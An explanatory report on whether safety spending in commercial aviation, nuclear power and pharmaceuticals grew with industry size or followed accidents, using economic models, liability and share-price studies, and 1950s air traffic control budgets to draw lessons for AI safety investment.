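# Safety Spending in Aviation, Nuclear Power and Pharmaceuticals as the Industries Grew, and What It Suggests for AI

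## The question, the three industries and how to measure the answer

Safety spending is money, staff or computing power used mainly to prevent or limit harm. Companies fund part of it, and customers, donors and governments fund the rest. Commercial aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals all spend heavily on safety today, but each began as a small industry with few rules. Why did their safety spending rise? It may have grown with the industries, as more flights, reactors and prescriptions brought in more revenue and left companies with more to lose. Or it may have stayed low until deaths led Congress to pass a law.

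The answer bears on artificial intelligence, a younger industry whose safety effort many people want to forecast. Researchers already often draw lessons for AI from older technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so from the nuclear field alone. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, hard to detect and quick to change, while a nuclear weapon is one narrow kind of device. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Comparing safety budgets requires less similarity between the industries than comparing arms control does. They need only have companies, customers, regulators and accidents, and AI has all of these.

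### Growth or accidents

Growth-led spending is safety spending that rises because the industry grows, with no accident before it. Accident-led spending rises because of a particular accident and the rules or alarm that follow.

Economists have a theoretical case for something close to the growth-led answer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarizes models in which a society makes a "pivot to safety" as it gets richer. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more, so they give up some growth to improve their chances of survival. The faster the value of extra consumption falls, the bigger the pivot. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) summarizes the idea as "Safety is a luxury." As evidence, the 2023 paper cites the rising share of spending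 that goes to health and a sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental regulations.

This theory supports growth-led spending less than it seems to, because it is about society getting richer, not an industry growing. Air travel can double in a decade without passengers getting richer, and the models make no particular prediction for that case. They also don't always predict that safety takes a rising share. In an early version of the same work, Aschenbrenner (2019) found that the best policy can shrink the fraction of workers in safety toward zero if safety spending is very effective against the danger and people's desire for more consumption declines slowly as they get richer.

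The argument that accidents drive safety spending rests mostly on individual episodes. In July 1996 a Trans World Airlines jumbo jet exploded off Long Island. President Clinton announced a commission within days, the commission delivered its first recommendations on September 9, and in October Congress appropriated over $400 million for explosives detectors and other security measures, according to the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security's *Final Report to President Clinton* (1997). Congress was responding to the alarm, well before investigators attributed the explosion to fuel vapor in a tank.

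But the same final report also contains an argument based on growth. Its central safety goal, to cut the fatal accident rate by a factor of five in ten years, is based on traffic forecasts. The commissioners reasoned that more flying at the same accident rate would mean more crashes.

The answer is probably a mixture, which is hard to test. A bigger industry has more accidents, other things equal. If every accident brings new rules that cost money, safety spending will track the size of the industry quite closely over several decades, even if all of it was a response to accidents. A long-run correlation between spending and size therefore does little to show whether growth or accidents drove the spending. It is more useful to check whether spending rose during stretches of growth with no major accident, and whether it jumped after accidents by more than traffic did.

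Timing isn't a perfect measure either, because people can act on the fear of an accident that hasn't happened. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, describe promoters of nuclear power in the 1950s who understood that one accident could destroy the industry or set it back many years. Spending driven by that fear counts as growth-led here, since no accident preceded it.

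### The three industries

American air traffic more than doubled between the end of the Second World War and 1956, according to the historical chronology of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The first US-built jet airliner entered service in October 1958, and by 1997 more than half a billion passengers a year were flying in the United States. The characteristic accident destroys an aircraft and kills most or all of the people aboard. It is sudden and public, and it usually leaves wreckage that helps investigators find the cause. The FAA writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft designs and runs air traffic control. Congress created it in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon. Before that, the Civil Aeronautics Administration and the Civil Aeronautics Board shared the work.

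Nuclear utilities sell electricity. Congress opened the technology to private companies in 1954, and by 1979 some 41 American utilities were running about 70 large plants, which supplied more than a tenth of the country's power. These figures come from *Nuclear Energy*, an essay that the physicist Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote just after the Three Mile Island accident. The industry's characteristic accident is a core melt. A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown because its radioactive material continues to decay. In a large reactor, this decay produces about 200,000 kilowatts during operation and still produces 8,500 kilowatts a week after shutdown. If cooling fails, the fuel melts, and radioactivity may get past the steel vessel and the concrete dome.

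The Atomic Energy Commission, the first nuclear regulator, had to both promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock judge that the two jobs proved incompatible inside one agency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the job of protecting the public in 1975. In its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2023), the NRC requested $1,006.4 million and about 2,949 full-time positions for fiscal 2024.

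The pharmaceutical industry grew quickly from the 1940s, with antibiotics. Its characteristic accident is harm to patients who took a drug as their doctors told them to. Unlike the victims of a plane crash, these patients are scattered, and each one may look like an ordinary case of illness or bad luck until someone compares the records. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960, is the best-known example. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug before a company may sell it in the United States. Drug companies therefore spend much of their safety money before they sell a drug, while airlines and utilities keep spending for as long as they operate.

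### What counts as safety spending

"Safety spending" can mean three different sums of money. The first is the regulator's budget, which is what an agency spends on writing rules, inspecting and enforcing. The second is compliance cost, which is what companies pay to meet those rules. The third is voluntary spending, which is what companies pay for safety beyond what the rules require, or before they require it.

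Regulators' budgets are the easiest figures to find, so people cite them more often than they deserve. The *Regulators' Budget* series, which the GW Regulatory Studies Center produces with Washington University in St. Louis, adds up federal spending and staff for regulation of every kind. The latest edition covers 77 departments and agencies from fiscal 1960 to 2024, according to the center's *Highlights of the Regulators’ Budget Report 1960-2024* (2026). The total includes border security and banking supervision as well as drug review, so it is a poor measure of safety spending. Individual agencies' budgets are hard to compare. The FAA's budget pays air traffic controllers, who provide a service that airlines would need in some form anyway, and the NRC has no equivalent. Budgets also leave out what industries spend to comply with rules, and a small office can write a rule that costs an industry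 billions.

Compliance costs are larger and harder to see. Trebbi and Zhang (2022) estimated them from payrolls in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*. They used detailed data on the occupations at each workplace, judged from task descriptions how much of each occupation's work is regulatory compliance, and added up the wages for that work. On average, firms spent 1.34 percent of their wage bill on compliance, though the share varied widely between industries and rose over time. The 2023 revision gives a range of 1.34 to 3.33 percent for 2002 to 2014, and puts the 2014 cost at $239 billion, or $289 billion with capital equipment included.

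Wages are a sensible place to look for compliance costs if most compliance consists of people filling in forms and checking things. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* reports that companies attribute 93 percent of their compliance costs to labor. That share probably does not hold for a nuclear plant, where meeting a new rule can mean pouring concrete and losing months of output. The estimate also covers government rules in general, so it is not a measure of safety spending.

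Voluntary spending is the least documented kind. In January 1997 Vice President Gore announced that Boeing would modify the rudders on hundreds of its 737s. Boeing didn't wait for a government order, and the White House commission expected it to finish many of the aircraft before regulators could have completed a rule. The spending was voluntary but not growth-led, since investigators already suspected the rudder in two fatal 737 crashes, in 1991 and 1994. For every case, we therefore have to ask separately whether a rule forced the spending and whether an accident prompted it.

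A good deal of safety spending can't be separated from the ordinary cost of doing business. Overhauling an engine helps an airline prevent crashes and keep to its timetable. A clinical trial shows, with the same patients and budget, whether a drug works and whether it hurts people. Quality control in a pill factory protects both the customer and the brand. Nuclear safety spending also serves more than one purpose. The safety chapter that accompanies *Nuclear Power Economics* (2003) in an MIT study of the industry's future says that preventing serious accidents protects public health, saves owners the billions of dollars that a lost plant would cost them, and maintains public confidence. When inspectors found a large corroded cavity in the lid of the Davis-Besse plant's reactor vessel in 2002, their discovery benefited both the plant's neighbors and its shareholders.

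Applying the word "mainly" in the definition of safety spending takes judgment, so two careful people could reach very different figures for an airline's safety spending without either being wrong. Changes in spending can be measured more reliably than levels. If a company or agency keeps its books the same way for twenty years, the trend is informative even when the starting figure is arbitrary. The added cost of one specific rule is also often easier to determine than the total.

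### Constant share and constant risk

The rest of this report relies mainly on three measures. The safety share is safety spending divided by the industry's total spending or revenue. Exposure is the amount of activity that can go wrong, such as flights, reactor-years or patients treated. Spending elasticity is the percentage change in safety spending for each one percent change in the size of the industry. The safety share stays constant when elasticity is 1, while an industry with an elasticity of 2 raises its safety spending by roughly twenty percent when it grows by ten percent.

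An industry that spends a constant share on safety does not necessarily keep its risk constant, even if it seems to be keeping its standards up. Let *N* be exposure and *p* the chance of an accident per unit of exposure. Expected accidents are *N* times *p*, so if *p* stays the same, they rise in proportion to the industry's exposure.

Weinberg did this calculation for reactors. If the chance of a serious release of radioactivity is 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the world should expect one such accident every 200 years with 100 reactors. With 10,000 reactors, which he thought possible if nuclear power became the main source of energy, it should expect one every two years, even though each reactor is as safe as before. Weinberg thought that "TV converts an accident anywhere into an accident everywhere," so he did not believe the public would accept accidents that often.

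He had the argument from aviation. The Swedish aeronautical engineer Bo Lundberg had warned that if air travel kept expanding at a fixed accident rate per passenger mile, there would be several serious accidents a day by about 2000, although the individual traveler would run no more risk than in 1960. (Weinberg's essay calls him Lindstrom; Weinberg (1981), in *The future of nuclear energy*, cites a 1963 report under the right name.)

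Aviation officials were still making the same calculation in the 1990s. Boeing projected that unless the global accident rate fell, an airliner would crash almost every week by 2015. GAO, the audit office of Congress, estimated that if flight hours grew and the rate stayed the same, fatal accidents in American general aviation (private and other non-airline flying) would rise from an average of 380 a year to 484 by 2007. The Los Angeles Times' *Are We Destined to Die in the Air?*, written after a 1991 runway collision in Los Angeles, predicted a major accident somewhere every two or three weeks in the new century, even with the rate still falling.

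The amount of money needed to keep the number of accidents constant depends on how spending affects *p*. There are two simple cases.

In the first, safety is bought flight by flight or reactor by reactor: inspections, crew training, guards at the gate. Call total safety spending *S*, so that each unit gets *S/N*. Suppose *p* falls as spending per unit to the power of minus *b*, where *b* measures how well the money works. With *b* = 1, doubling the money per flight halves the chance of a crash. With *b* = 2 it cuts the chance to a quarter. Writing *k* for a constant, expected accidents are:

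N × p = N × k × (S/N)^(−b) = k × N^(1+b) × S^(−b)

For that to stay level while *N* grows, *S* has to grow as N^(1 + 1/b). With *b* = 1 the exponent is 2, so an industry that doubles needs four times the money. This is because, with twice as many flights, each must be half as dangerous, which takes twice the spending per flight and four times the spending in total. With *b* = 2 the exponent is 1.5, and an industry that doubles needs about 2.8 times the money.

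The other case is a design fix. An industry pays once to work out a better warning system or valve, and every aircraft or reactor benefits. Here *p* depends on total spending and not on spending per unit:

N × p = N × k × S^(−b)

Now *S* only needs to grow as N^(1/b). If the industry doubles in size, spending must double when *b* = 1, but only rise to about 1.4 times its previous level when *b* = 2.

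| How spending reduces risk | b | Total spending needed when exposure doubles | Required spending elasticity | Safety share, if revenue also doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per unit | 1 | 4 times | 2 | doubles |
| Per unit | 2 | 2.8 times | 1.5 | rises by 41% |
| Shared design | 1 | 2 times | 1 | unchanged |
| Shared design | 2 | 1.4 times | 0.5 | falls by 29% |

A constant share keeps the number of accidents constant in only one of these four rows. Aschenbrenner made the same point with a more general formula, in which danger rises with total consumption to the power ε and falls with total safety spending to the power β. With a fixed share for safety, danger grows without limit when ε is larger than β and shrinks toward zero when ε is smaller. It settles at a steady level only when the two are equal, an assumption he calls "knife-edge."

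Translating the per-unit case into his terms gives ε = 1 + *b* and β = *b*. The gap between them is always exactly one. So where safety has to be bought unit by unit, a fixed share lets accidents grow in proportion to the industry, however effective the money is. (One difference in the stakes: Aschenbrenner was writing about catastrophes that end civilization, for which a steady yearly risk means near-certain disaster in the long run. An airline industry can survive a steady handful of crashes.)

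Real industries sit somewhere between the two cases. The White House commission credited the major advances in aviation safety to better airframes, engines, communications and radar, and most of these look like shared design improvements. In early nuclear power, lessons from one plant probably carried over less neatly to the next, because the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to encourage different reactor designs and had to judge license applications case by case. The distinction already appears in economic work on AI. One result in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) depends on assuming that devoting a given share of computing power to safety produces no more safety research as total computing power grows. If the part of safety research that uses computing power instead scales with the square root of the total, the terms for computing growth cancel out.

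Figures from the MIT study show how much the difference between the cases matters. The study estimated that if the world's nuclear capacity tripled by 2050 with existing technology, there would be four accidents with core damage over fifty years, and it set the acceptable maximum at one. It therefore recommended cutting the frequency of core damage tenfold, from about 1 in 10,000 reactor-years to 1 in 100,000, which would lower the expected number of accidents to 0.4. With *b* = 1 in the formulas, if utilities had to buy that improvement reactor by reactor, each reactor would need ten times the safety spending, and with three times as many reactors the total would be thirty times as large. If a better design provided the improvement for all of them, ten times the spending would be enough. The value of *b* is a guess, so these multiples are only illustrations. But designers of advanced reactors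 said that their plants already met the target, and the MIT group found the claim plausible, which suggests that it expected most of the gain to come from design.

### Prices, traffic and accident rates

Budget series in current dollars exaggerate growth, sometimes greatly. By the GW Regulatory Studies Center's count, federal regulators spent $533 million in 1960, and the president's budget proposed $70.0 billion for fiscal 2017, a 131-fold increase. In constant 2009 dollars, the increase is 20-fold, from about $3 billion to $61 billion. Staff grew about fivefold, from a little over 57,000 to almost 279,000. All three multiples are correct, so people can choose the one that best supports their argument.

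The next correction after inflation is for exposure. In 1997 the FAA projected more than 800 million passengers in the United States for 2007, three times the number in 1980. On that projection, an aviation safety budget that doubled in constant dollars over those years would have shrunk by a third per passenger. Whether that would have made flying more dangerous depends, again, on how much of the money went to things that every flight shares.

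A falling accident rate also doesn't prove that safety spending rose. Ma (2025) reported in *Fortune* that by one metric air travel gets about twice as safe nearly every decade. The White House commission's figures show that the fatal accident rate in the United States fell dramatically between 1950 and 1970, then hardly changed for two decades, and was about 0.3 per million departures when the commission reported. Airlines bought jets because they were fast and cheap to run per seat. Jet engines also failed less often than the piston engines they replaced, which lowered *p* without any spending by a safety department. During the two flat decades, spending may have stalled, or it may have risen with each increase preventing fewer accidents.

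The accident record for reactors is too short to support strong conclusions either way. By the end of 2002, American light-water plants, the standard commercial type, had run for 2,679 reactor-years with one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island in March 1979. Weinberg wrote that he had been comfortable with the record before that accident, which he counted as about 1,500 reactor-years without a meltdown, including the Navy's reactors.

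## What companies spend on safety without an accident or a rule

Safety spending can rise without an accident or a new law, either because customers get richer and are willing to pay more for safety, or because companies decide that an accident would cost them too much. Economists have modeled both explanations and tested parts of each.

### What people will pay to avoid death

The usual measure of the demand for safety is the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This measures what people will pay to reduce small risks, not what a particular person's life is worth. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic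 Analysis* (2021) puts the figure at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, partly because of inflation.

The income elasticity of this value is the percentage by which it changes when income changes by one percent. If the elasticity is 1, someone whose income doubles will pay twice as much for the same reduction in risk, which is the same share of income as before. People offer a growing share as their income rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

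Many estimates come from wages, since dangerous jobs have to pay more to attract workers. Costa and Kahn (2004), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980*, estimated the value of a statistical life in America at ten-year intervals and found an income elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7. Hammitt, Liu and Liu (2022), in *Is Survival a Luxury Good?*, give reasons to doubt a figure that high, using 16 years of data from Taiwan on more than 10,000 workers a year and death rates for 26 industries. Between 1982 and 1997, the value of a statistical life there rose fivefold while household earnings rose 60 percent, which implies an elasticity of two or more before any correction. But workers choose their jobs, so the risk and pay of the job a person holds reflect more than income. Correcting for that choice lowered the elasticity to between two-thirds and one. Hammitt, Liu and Liu think the same problem affects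 the American estimate.

Governments have mostly settled on an income elasticity of 1 for the value of a statistical life (VSL). The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* adopted it in 2013. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* (2025) also uses 1, and advises analysts to try 0.5 as well when they adjust the VSL for individual rich countries.

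### When the safety share rises with income

Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, wanted to know why Americans spent 5.2 percent of their resources on health in 1950 and 15.4 percent in 2000. In their simplest model, people divide their income between consumption *c* and health spending *h*. Health spending lengthens life, and lifetime well-being is the number of years lived times *u(c)*, the enjoyment from a year at consumption *c*. The best division is:

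h / c = η_h / η_c

Here η_h is the percentage gain in life expectancy from one percent more health spending, and η_c is the percentage gain in a year's enjoyment from one percent more consumption. The health share rises with income if η_c falls faster than η_h.

Whether it does depends mainly on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. A household with two cars gains little from a third, for example, but would still gain a full year from living a year longer. Hall and Jones write enjoyment as *u(c)* = *b* + *c*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where the constant *b* reflects the value of being alive at all. If γ is 2, then η_c is 1/(*bc* − 1). An 80 percent rise in consumption that takes *bc* from 5 to 9 then halves η_c from 1/4 to 1/8, which doubles the ratio of health spending to consumption if η_h doesn't change.

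Much health spending treats illness, so it isn't safety spending in the sense used here. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, which came out in final form in 2016, models a wider class of life-saving goods that includes airbags and pollution scrubbers. (He has since applied similar reasoning to AI risk.) In his model the death rate equals *h*^(−β), where β measures how well the spending works. As a society gets richer, each life becomes more valuable to save, but earlier spending has also left fewer deaths to prevent. The share of workers and scientists devoted to saving lives rises only if the first effect is stronger, and the condition for that is:

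γ > 1 + β

If γ is smaller, the share shrinks toward zero. Jones estimates β at roughly 0.29, based on American death rates falling 1.2 percent a year from 1960 to 2007 while real health spending rose 4.1 percent a year. So γ has to be above about 1.3 to keep the share from shrinking. Estimates from asset prices and labor supply are often above 1.5, though some studies of how people shift consumption over time suggest a γ below 1. Health also rose from about 7 percent of American research spending in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, as the model predicts for a high γ. Jones concedes that health research may simply have followed health spending that was rising for other reasons.

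The share of spending that goes to safety rises more easily in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because technology itself makes the world more dangerous. A planner spends nothing on safety until society reaches a certain level of wealth. After that, the safety share rises whatever the value of γ, but civilization has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. In their illustrative simulation, which starts in 1949, the planner spends nothing on safety for about a century. They call this delay potentially unappealing and show that small changes to the formula for danger would remove it.

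The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version of the model, in which consumption created the danger. According to a *Summary* of his argument, he thinks that technology is a more plausible source and that, without the link to consumption, the model gives little reason to expect risk to fall. The later version does make danger depend on technology.

These models fit some of the wage estimates but not others. When γ is above 1, the value of a year of life grows at least γ times as fast as consumption, so Jones's condition needs an income elasticity above about 1.3. Costa and Kahn's estimate meets this condition, but the official figure of 1 and the range that Hammitt and colleagues found do not. By the last two estimates, people spend more on safety as they get richer, but probably not a larger share of their income.

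### What an accident costs a company

All of these models also assume that somebody picks the best level of safety for everyone, but nobody sets an airline's maintenance budget that way. A company that cares only about profit will spend on safety until another dollar saves it less than a dollar in expected losses.

Suppose an airline buys safety flight by flight, spending *s* on each, and the chance of a crash is *k* × *s*^(−*b*), where *b* now measures how well the money works. Let *L* be what a crash costs the airline itself. The cheapest choice is the *s* that minimizes *s* + *kL* × *s*^(−*b*), which is:

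s = (bkL)^(1/(1+b))

With *b* = 1, this is the square root of *kL*. An airline that bears a hundredth of the harm from a crash therefore spends a tenth of what it would spend if it bore all the harm.

The number of flights doesn't appear in the formula. If the airline doubles in size, it spends the same on each flight and twice as much in total, which is growth-led spending with an elasticity of 1. Crashes also double, and keeping them level would take four times the original spending. A larger airline may have a more valuable brand to lose, but even if *L* doubles along with the airline, total spending rises to only 2.8 times its original level. Spending on design fixes that every flight shares rises by 41 percent when the airline doubles in size, but it would need to double to keep crashes level. The profit motive therefore makes safety spending grow with the industry, but not by enough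 to stop the number of accidents from rising.

How much a company spends then depends on *L*. The most obvious part of *L* is the lost equipment. The risk of losing it gives the owner of a reactor worth billions a strong reason to spend on safety, an airline with hundreds of planes a weaker one, and a drug maker none, because a patient's death doesn't damage the factory.

Companies also have a reason to spend on safety because victims or their families can sue. This threat is strong in aviation, where everyone knows after a crash who died and which airline was flying, but it is weaker when the harm comes late or could have had several causes. Doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women for some thirty years before researchers linked it in 1971 to a rare cancer in their daughters. Many companies had sold the same drug, and few of the daughters could show whose pills their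 mothers had taken. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let them collect from manufacturers according to market share, but by then the people who had made the decisions in the 1940s had mostly left. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so the prospect of damages beyond that amount gives it no further reason to spend on safety.

Insurance weakens both of these motives. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, note that airlines are insured against most direct costs of an accident. In principle, insurers could restore the motives by charging careless airlines more, but crashes are too rare for an insurer to learn much from an airline's own record. At the 1997 American rate of about 0.3 fatal accidents per million departures, an airline with half a million departures a year would average one fatal accident every six or seven years,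 and an airline twice as dangerous would average one every three or four. An insurer could need decades of crash records to tell the two airlines apart, so it has to judge their maintenance and training instead.

Airlines can't insure against losing customers, but passengers know little about how airlines differ in safety. Moses and Savage write in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety* that it isn't clear whether people generally overestimate or underestimate the chance of an accident. Savage writes elsewhere that safety is arguably an airline's most important quality, yet airlines rarely compete on it openly. A careless airline's crash may also frighten passengers away from flying altogether, in which case careful airlines lose business too.

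### Airline crashes and share prices

Share prices offer a way to add up these losses. Economists compare an airline's share price after a crash with the price they would have expected from movements in the wider market. The difference is an estimate, by people with money at stake, of everything the crash will cost the company that insurance won't cover. (It leaves out the insurance premiums that the airline was already paying, so it understates the full motive somewhat.)

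Borenstein and Zimmerman studied how airline accidents affected passenger demand and share value. They found little or no drop in demand after accidents that happened before Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, and only weak signs of a drop after later ones. Moses and Savage put the drop after deregulation at about 15 percent of one month's revenue, or some $40 million for an average jet airline. The loss in share value averaged only $4.5 million. Investors may have expected most of the passengers to come back, and an airline saves some costs when it carries fewer people.

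That loss is much smaller than the harm from a crash. Even at only $1 million per life, a crash that killed 100 people would do $100 million of damage, more than twenty times what the shareholders lost.

An average over all crashes might hide a larger loss for airlines that were at fault. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, therefore separated crashes by who was at fault. In research of this kind reported in Regulation (1987), airlines lost an average of 2.4 percent of their share value, or $7.3 million, after crashes caused by pilot error, and nothing after other crashes. Investors do seem to distinguish bad airlines from unlucky ones, as they must for the market to reward safety, but the loss is still small.

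Aircraft makers lose more. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found an average loss of $21.3 million after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure, and concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain all of it. This makes sense, since a design flaw affects every aircraft of that type and every airline thinking of buying one. However, Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, attributed the large share price movements they found after airline accidents to short-term trading, and saw no direct motive for safety in them.

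### Profits and competition

A company may also want to spend on safety but lack the cash. Nancy Rose, an economist then at MIT, studied airlines amid worries that their good safety record had depended on the Civil Aeronautics Board, which limited price competition until deregulation. According to a Cato Institute article, if the protected airlines had kept safety above what the FAA required, lower fares might force them to give up some of that margin.

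In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose compared the finances and accident records of 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits tended to go with more accidents, especially at smaller airlines, though bad management could easily cause both. If low profits are part of the cause, voluntary safety spending depends on an industry's profits as well as its size, and a fast-growing industry with thin margins may spend very little.

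A similar comparison in nuclear power gave a more encouraging result. After states opened electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that weren't. Safety did not get worse after the sales, and by some measures it improved, while the reactors produced more power.

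The likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. Preventing small failures keeps it running, so the new owners could pursue safety and revenue together. Core melts are too rare for the study to measure their risk well. Federal inspectors were watching both groups of reactors, so the study shows that competition needn't erode safety where rules already exist.

### Drug makers

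The financial penalties for drug companies look much larger. Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) found that when companies recalled drugs or cars, their shareholders lost far more than the recalls themselves cost. Competitors' shareholders lost money too.

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a clinical trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck's shares lost 27 percent of their value, more than $25 billion, in a day, and in 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits. It also lost a product with sales of about $2.5 billion a year, whereas an airline can keep flying its other planes after a crash.

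A penalty this large ought to give companies a strong motive to make safe drugs, but it also gives them a motive not to find out whether their drugs cause harm. Vioxx had been on the market for five years, but heart attacks are so common among older patients that no single doctor could have spotted the extra ones among those taking it. The company would be penalized only if there was proof of harm, and it was running many of the studies that could supply that proof. Crash investigators, by contrast, don't rely on the airline to find out that a plane has crashed.

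### The control center at Newark

Airlines sometimes paid for safety before any rule required it. In December 1935, a group of them opened the first airway traffic control center, at Newark, New Jersey, to keep their planes apart on the way to a crowded airport. Two more centers followed, in Chicago and Cleveland. The federal government took over all three on July 6, 1936, and built and staffed every new center from then on, according to *Aviation*, a history of federal spending written for the Congressional Research Service (Fischer and Kirk, 1999).

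This is about as clear a case of growth-led spending as aviation offers, because the airlines acted when more traffic made collisions more likely. Their center lasted seven months under private management. A collision involves two aircraft, so one airline can't protect itself by being careful, and the center had no authority over private pilots or anyone else who didn't want to cooperate. Each airline also benefited from the center whether or not it paid a fair share. When there are only a few companies, they can get around this problem for a while, but that gets harder as an industry grows.

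### The liability cap for nuclear power

For very large accidents, the obstacle to voluntary safety spending is that no company could pay for the damage. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and destroy $7 billion of property. Private insurers were willing to cover $60 million per reactor. Utilities and equipment makers said they wouldn't build reactors with so little coverage, and Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act the same year. The act added $500 million in government coverage and capped total liability to the public at $560 million, or 8 percent of the property damage in the study's worst case.

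Congress later moved most of the cost to the industry. Each reactor now carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, every reactor owner has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in installments, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. By comparison, the Japanese government estimated in 2016 that compensation and off-site cleanup after the Fukushima accident would cost over $100 billion.

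Critics say the liability cap weakens the motive for safety, because owners ignore harm they will never pay for. They also call it a subsidy, and economists have tried to estimate its size. Dubin and Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the rules of 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes corrected their method and got $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated around $600,000. The estimates vary so widely because they depend on the chance of an accident much worse than any the United States has had.

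Defenders of the liability cap reply that owners have plenty to lose even with it. After Three Mile Island, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well below the cap, while cleaning up the plant cost about $1 billion. Without the cap, a utility facing $100 billion in claims would go bankrupt before paying them all, so limited liability would still protect its shareholders. Owners also have to help pay for each other's accidents, which gives them a reason to watch each other, as they began to do through an industry body after Three Mile Island.

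The defenders are probably right about ordinary accidents, since the cap has never applied. The cap matters most for a large utility with several plants, which could pay well over its share of $16 billion before going bankrupt. It matters less for a small company with a single reactor, which could never have paid for a disaster on that scale.

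## Public spending on air traffic control before and after the 1956 collision

After the federal government took over the airlines' control centers in 1936, Congress decided how much the country spent on keeping aircraft apart. Budget figures exist for almost every year since the 1920s, which makes them a good way to check whether public safety spending follows traffic or crashes. Histories often say the money followed one crash, the 1956 collision of two airliners over the Grand Canyon, and the budget acts of that summer support about half of that account.

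The FAA's table of appropriations for itself and its predecessors starts with $550,000 in fiscal 1927. (Fiscal years then ran from July to June and took the name of the year they ended.) The total reached $10.4 million in 1932, fell to $5.5 million in 1935 during the Depression, and recovered to $10.9 million in 1938. According to Fischer and Kirk, passenger-miles doubled between 1934 and 1938, while appropriations rose 42 percent. In 1942 the total jumped to $224.8 million, mostly because the country wanted airports for the war.

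Fischer and Kirk also give a narrower series for spending on the airways, meaning air routes and their radio beacons, radars, control centers and controllers. This spending rose from $51.0 million in 1946 to $130.1 million in 1950, roughly doubling after inflation. Among the early figures, this rise comes closest to spending driven by the industry's growth, though a run of airline crashes in 1947 had also led President Truman to appoint a safety board.

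### Less money for nearly three times the traffic

Airway spending then dropped and didn't pass its 1950 level again until fiscal 1957. The table compares airway spending, adjusted for consumer price inflation, with the passenger-miles US airlines flew, using their trade association's figures.

| Year | Airway spending ($ million) | In 1961 dollars ($ million) | Passenger-miles (billion) | 1961 dollars per 1,000 passenger-miles |
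|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 130.1 | 161 | 10.2 | 15.8 |
| 1956 | 123.8 | 136 | 27.6 | 4.9 |
| 1957 | 208.6 | 222 | 31.3 | 7.1 |
| 1958 | 302.8 | 313 | 31.5 | 9.9 |
| 1961 | 515.6 | 516 | 39.8 | 12.9 |

The spending elasticity is the logarithm of the change in spending divided by the logarithm of the change in traffic. From 1950 to 1956 it was about −0.2, as traffic rose 170 percent and real spending fell 16 percent. From 1956 to 1961 it was about 3.6. Over the whole eleven years it was 0.9, so spending grew almost in step with traffic overall, but not steadily. The government let spending per passenger-mile fall by more than two-thirds by 1956, then made up most of the difference by 1961.

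Passenger-miles are an imperfect measure of controllers' workload, since a bigger plane carries more passengers but is still one plane to direct. Aircraft movements grew more slowly than passenger-miles, so using them instead would move both elasticities further from 1. The fiscal and calendar years also don't quite match. Neither problem is big enough to change the conclusion.

*FAA's Silver Anniversary* (Milner and Garonzik, 1983), a history in the FAA's staff magazine, reports that the Civil Aeronautics Administration had only as many staff in 1955 as in 1947, though passenger traffic had doubled since 1949. In 1948 a technical commission had recommended that the government replace its 1930s airways with radar and better radio beacons. The Truman administration adopted the plan, but the money then went to the Korean War. Under Eisenhower, officials at the Commerce Department, which oversaw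 the aviation agency, repeatedly cut its budget and staff. One of them, Under Secretary Robert Murray, said in a 1953 report that the government was doing an effective job on safety.

At the end of 1952, the airways had only one long-range radar, a war-surplus set on loan from the military. Elsewhere, controllers worked out each plane's position from the pilot's radio reports and couldn't place it to within five miles. They therefore kept planes at the same altitude at least ten minutes apart, which took up more airspace the faster the planes flew.

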